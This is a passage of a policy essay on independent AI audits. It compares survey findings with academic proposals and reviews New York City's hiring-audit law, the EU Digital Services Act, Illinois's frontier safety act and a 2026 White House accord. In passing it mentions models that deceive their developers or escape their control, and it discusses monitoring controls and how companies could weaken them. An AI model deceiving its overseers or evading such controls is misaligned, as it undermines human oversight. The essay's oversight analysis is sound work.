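In "Outsider Oversight" (2022), Raji and colleagues favour accredited auditors and an audit oversight board, but the survey's respondents placed both accreditation and a centralised body among their three lowest priorities. Most respondents (73%) also wanted any government regulation of AI audits to be divided among agencies that each oversee their own industry.

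Part of the conflict comes from the survey's questions. Respondents put 13 options in order, so a person who liked all 13 still had to place one last. Accreditation's low rank shows that few people thought it urgent, but not how many opposed it. The central body that proved unpopular would oversee AI systems, whereas "Outsider Oversight" proposes a board to oversee the auditors.

The preference for sector regulators is a more direct challenge. The journalist among the interviewees defended it by saying that auditing an algorithm takes expertise in the field where it is used. But sector regulators and a single board could divide the work. A housing agency could decide what an audit of tenant-screening software must test, and the board could set rules on conflicts of interest and discipline auditors in every sector. The PCAOB already does both for the auditors of public companies in all industries.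 Raji and colleagues would have to give up part of their proposal, because they also want the board to determine the scope and standards of audits.

Accreditation could also be required only for legally mandated audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues worry that it would become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists, community groups and independent researchers, but under this limit anyone could still run an uninvited test like Gender Shades. The two papers are therefore mostly compatible, though they disagree about how soon to accredit anyone. Experience in other industries is better evidence of whether accreditation works than this survey is, because respondents had hardly any accredited AI auditors to judge by.

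Opinion may have shifted since 2021. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who worked on AI audits, model evaluations, technical standards or training. The interviewees supported accreditation and certification but disagreed about who should grant them, and some doubted that certificates would make auditors' work more consistent. This was a different, smaller group, chosen partly for its knowledge of certification, so the contrast with the survey is only weak evidence of a shift.

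People still judge auditors by reputation. Interviewees for *Audit Cards* (2025), which concerns reports on AI evaluations, said they formed impressions of evaluators from their past work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, found that more than half of the documents did not specify a role for the auditor. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, more than 12,000 people in Britain work in AI assurance, which covers audits and other checks, but they have no agreed list of skills and no professional body. The government has set up a consortium to help change that. One member, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, called it a step towards "a recognised and respected profession" in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

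### Which audits changed something

The survey recorded how many auditors felt powerless but did not trace what became of particular audits. Birhane, Steed and colleagues tried to do that in *AI auditing* (2024), with Raji again a co-author. They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, some of them commentaries on auditing, and examined work by journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms, consultants and companies. They looked at the auditors' goals and methods and at what changed afterwards, counting even press coverage as an effect.

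Academic audits seldom had a clear effect when they appeared, although a few, such as Gender Shades, became influential later. Journalists' audits had the most effect. Birhane and colleagues credit audits by ProPublica and The Markup with inspiring official action, including a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, sued the British Home Office, which then abandoned an algorithm for sorting visa applications. The effects of consultants' audits were mostly unclear. HireVue announced changes after ORCAA's audit, but only once a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

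Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's effect depends more on its goal, target, scope and communication than on the type of auditor or the timing. They also find that auditors do better when they name a company and say what it should change. These conclusions are plausible, but their method cannot establish them. They gathered academic papers in bulk but chose two of the most prominent news outlets and six prominent civil society organisations for comparison. Famous investigations will look effective next to an average conference paper. Consultants also work in confidence, so the study would miss an audit that led a company to quietly repair its product.

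The cases show how an audit's findings can be enforced. ProPublica and The Markup could not order Facebook to do anything, and Foxglove could not order the Home Office to, but the Justice Department and the courts could. Better access would not have secured a promise of repairs for the 28 auditors in the survey who lacked one. Birhane and colleagues note that even in-house auditors, who see the most, may fail to persuade their own managers.

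### A standard method and its first tests

By 2026 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had produced the sort of common method that auditors lacked in 2021. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) call their method "assurance" to distinguish it from an audit, which they see as examining a finished system's results to find fault. Their assessor also studies how people built the system, ideally at every stage of its development, and recommends improvements. They count anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system as a third party, which is a looser test of independence than the one in either 2022 paper.

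The assessor first identifies who fills each of six roles, from the leaders who commissioned the system to the people it affects, then interviews them and collects data, code and documents. A table sets out four levels of quality, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", for each part of the work, with separate scores for the process and the outcome. Finally, the whole system receives one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge, so a company that withholds its data cannot pass.

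Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already shut down. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed the project partly to show that the business was doing something with AI. A designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. Seven people took part, and one who would use the system said there was no way to get concrete information about its effects on the people it served.

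These are useful discoveries, and a test of error rates would have missed both. But the researchers collected no data on either system's performance, so they tested only the half of their method that deals with process. They interviewed no one who needed housing. They also had no comparison group, and an experienced manager asking ordinary questions might have learned the same things about the tagging tool. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

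The researchers found six outside experts through their own contacts and referrals. After a ten-minute presentation, the experts mostly thought the method was sound. Three thought errors could arise, for example because assessors would judge the same evidence differently. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business better.

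That was also the biggest obstacle in the 2021 survey, and a better method does not remove it. Kim and colleagues accept that companies currently have too little reason to take part. They suggest assessing systems early, when problems cost less to fix, and studying whether publishing the reports regularly would put pressure on companies. They have not yet tested either idea.

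## Audit rules since 2022 compared with the two papers' proposals

Companies can refuse an outside assessment unless a law requires one. Since 2022, a city, a US state and the European Union have made some audits mandatory, and six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

### Advice from the US Commerce Department

In April 2023, NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold the makers and users of AI systems accountable. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals. Goodman (2024) used these comments to develop eight recommendations for the federal government in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*.

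NTIA first recommended that agencies work with outsiders on guidelines for AI audits, including standards for certifying auditors. It also said agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed, in some cases both before and after release. A government body that covers all industries could keep registers of high-risk systems, harmful incidents and completed audits. NTIA also reported one commenter's view that if auditors can be sued for false assurance, as accountants can, an AI audit should be as close as possible to a yes-or-no question.

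Much of this matches the two papers' proposals. "Outsider Oversight" proposed certified auditors, an incident system and a register of audits, and "Who Audits the Auditors?" made compulsory audits its first recommendation. The match is weak evidence that either paper influenced NTIA, because the agency also had more than a thousand comments to draw on, and anyone who takes the auditing of company accounts as a model would probably propose similar things. Goodman's report also differs from "Outsider Oversight" in leaving open whether the cross-industry work needs a new body.

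The advice was not binding, and part of it relied on tasks that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given to the standards agency NIST. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump signed a new order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary pre-release review of the most advanced models.

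### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, was an early test of compulsory audits. An employer that uses software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor compares pass rates by sex, race and combinations of the two. By including combinations, the law goes further than the pymetrics audit did. If 32% of Black women and 50% of everyone else pass, the summary must show a ratio of 0.64. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and still comply.

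Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues reported in 2024 that 155 student investigators had checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it covers only software that replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, which may mean that the software was fair or that employers with worse results decided the law did not apply to them.

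The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Respondents to the 2021 survey overwhelmingly wanted compulsory audits, but New York's experience suggests that a mandate achieves little if auditees decide whether it applies to them and the regulator does little to check.

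### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives auditees less discretion. The Act is not specific to AI, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society and undergo an independent audit every year. Many of these services depend on algorithms to rank posts and target advertisements.

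The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and Article 37 of the Act is meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, must promise not to do so for twelve months afterwards, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and respond to a critical report within a month by adopting the recommendations or explaining why it hasn't.

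The Act also gives some outsiders a right to data without a contract, unlike the American rules described here. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data if they are studying risks to society in the EU, belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. A wider group, including researchers at non-profits, can get data that is already public on the platform. This addresses part of the complaint in "Outsider Oversight" about legal threats to people who collect public data on their own. These rights would not have helped the Gender Shades team, because a service that classifies faces for business customers is not a large online platform.

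### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act applies mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning an incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. An outside auditor must check the company's compliance every year. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework of the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

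Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The audit clause never requires the developer to change auditors, so an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat trial replaced this same arrangement, in which the auditee chooses its own auditor.

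The Senate's text gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. To protect trade secrets or security, however, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. An auditor who cannot keep notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

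The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The report must also name the people who did the work, describe their method and evidence, and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. Anyone could therefore read most of an Illinois report and quote from it, whereas HireVue's non-disclosure agreement made it difficult to do the same with its audit.

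The main weakness is that the developer sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. It writes them into its own plan, and the auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements and followed that plan. For example, a plan might require extra safeguards only once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. The company could pass the audit by running its tests and applying its rule correctly, even if most biologists thought the threshold far too high. The pymetrics auditors were in a similar position when they agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, although regulators, not the company, had written that rule.

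### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

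The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. They will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board review by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also odd, since an auditor could start work a month before the company has decided what its controls must achieve.

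The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls worked. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". In the accord, that monitoring was part of the controls themselves. This may be loose drafting, but if the companies take it literally, the auditor will be running one of the safeguards it is supposed to check.

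### The four regimes side by side

The table compares the regimes on the five features that "Outsider Oversight" used for older audit systems.

| Feature | New York City | EU Digital Services Act | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Hiring and promotion software; pass rates by sex and race | Very large platforms and search engines; compliance with the Act, including its rules on risk | Large frontier developers; compliance with the Act and the company's own plan | Six signatories; whether internal controls work |
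| Independence | Employer or vendor hires and pays; auditor may have no stake in either | Platform hires and pays; limits on other work; ten-year maximum | Developer hires and pays; no financial interest either way; no rotation | Company hires; "independent" left undefined |
| Access | No right of access in the law | Relevant data and premises | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | No agreed terms |
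| Professional standards | No accreditation | Proven expertise and professional ethics; no special accreditation | Demonstrated competence; "generally accepted auditing standards" | No qualifications set |
| After the audit | Public summary; no pass mark | Public report with redactions; company must answer criticism | Public summary and redacted report; state can sue | Report to a board committee |

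Every regime lets the company being audited pick its auditor, and none appears to create anything like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' work. Illinois and the EU ban fees that depend on the audit's result, which stops a company from paying outright for a clean report, but it can still hire whichever firm has been easiest on others.

More access would not settle this either. After leading companies promised to let outside evaluators into their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make sure the results were useful. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly questioned whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

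### Reports from the people harmed

Both 2022 papers proposed using reports of harm to help decide what to audit. California, New York and Illinois have all created a duty to report, but it falls on the developer. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A developer can report only what it knows about, and it has an obvious reason to prefer that a borderline case not qualify.

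Illinois also plans a channel for the public to report incidents. Under the Senate's text, state officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The definition of an incident is a larger limit, because it covers only deaths and injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Neither the hypothetical Maria Lopez, who was turned down for a flat because software attributed someone else's eviction record to her, nor sixty people with the same complaint could use the channel.

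Illinois requires an audit every year, so reports do not trigger one. The state will exempt individual reports from freedom-of-information requests and publish anonymised totals from 2029. This protects companies that report honestly and may encourage them to do so, but outside researchers will lack the detail they need to choose a system to test. The people most likely to notice everyday errors by AI systems still have no national system for reporting them, four years after "Outsider Oversight" proposed one.

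### Who will do the audits

Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession needed to carry out the audit Illinois requires does not exist. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from accounting, where it refers to a definite set of rules, but there is no such set for the safety of frontier models. In practice, the developer hires the auditor and so will be the first to decide whether the auditor is competent, while the attorney general can object only later. The problem will spread if other governments follow. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

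Executives in the audit business want rules on who can enter it. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. In a related argument, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, writes in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper and worse ones.

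Both firms would gain from such rules, because an accreditation requirement would give work to already accredited firms and keep out some of their competitors, including the journalists and community groups that Costanza-Chock and colleagues worried about. Desai is still right about the gap in the accord. Of the proposals, reviewing auditors' work also has the best support from the experience of the PCAOB and Gujarat.

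The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has published its own minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a hostile but specific critique, finds that the conditions do not cover an evaluator's recent employment at the company, past consulting for it or pending job offers from it. They also cannot address an evaluator's fear of losing future access after a harsh report. The Illinois ban on financial interests may have the same gaps, because it is written for the relationship between the developer and the audit firm. An audit team member hoping for a job at the developer might have to disclose that as a conflict but could apparently stay on the team.

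The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Of the 2026 proposals, this is the closest to the oversight board and central fund in "Outsider Oversight". To match the Gujarat reforms, the body would also have to assign the evaluators and repeat some of their tests.

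The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, is more concerned with what auditors examine. Its *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that impartial assessors must be free to choose what they investigate and to describe what they find. Its 2026 article adds that a badly built system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The freedom that *Assessing AI* calls for is hard to combine with an audit required by law, which has to cover the same questions at every company. Illinois sets the question but gives auditors considerable freedom in how they report the answer. Under the accord, a company could use the contract to narrow both the audit's scope and the auditor's freedom to report. On neglected harms, Illinois and the accord both concentrate on the dangers of the most capable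 models, and neither would have led to an audit of HireVue.

### Starting before the standards exist

Waiting for a mature profession has drawbacks too. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by the group Fathom, argues that every recognised assurance profession grew out of decades of practice, usually after failures in the market, rather than from a design drawn up in advance. Companies' accounts had no standard form of verification before the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, and the rest of the system developed over the next seventy years. An auditor who spends 2027 inside a frontier developer will learn which records matter and which tests a company can game. A committee drafting standards without that experience would probably get some wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, also wants practice to advance alongside longer-term standards, although its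 members have an interest in a period when they can choose their auditors and no standard binds them.

The history of accounting also supports the other side. Accountants practised under published standards for decades before Enron's collapse persuaded Congress that their work needed inspection. Gujarat's auditors had worked for more than a decade before the trial and had learned what their clients would pay for. Habits formed in the first years of AI auditing could be just as hard to break, and firms that profit from loose rules will lobby to keep those rules.

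Early audits are more useful to later standard-setters if outsiders can read them. Illinois's requirement to publish the method, the evidence reviewed and the auditors' conflicts would let a critic compare two reports and ask why one firm examined something that another ignored. Those audits cannot begin until 2028, by which time the accord's auditors could have been reporting to committees of their clients' boards for a year.
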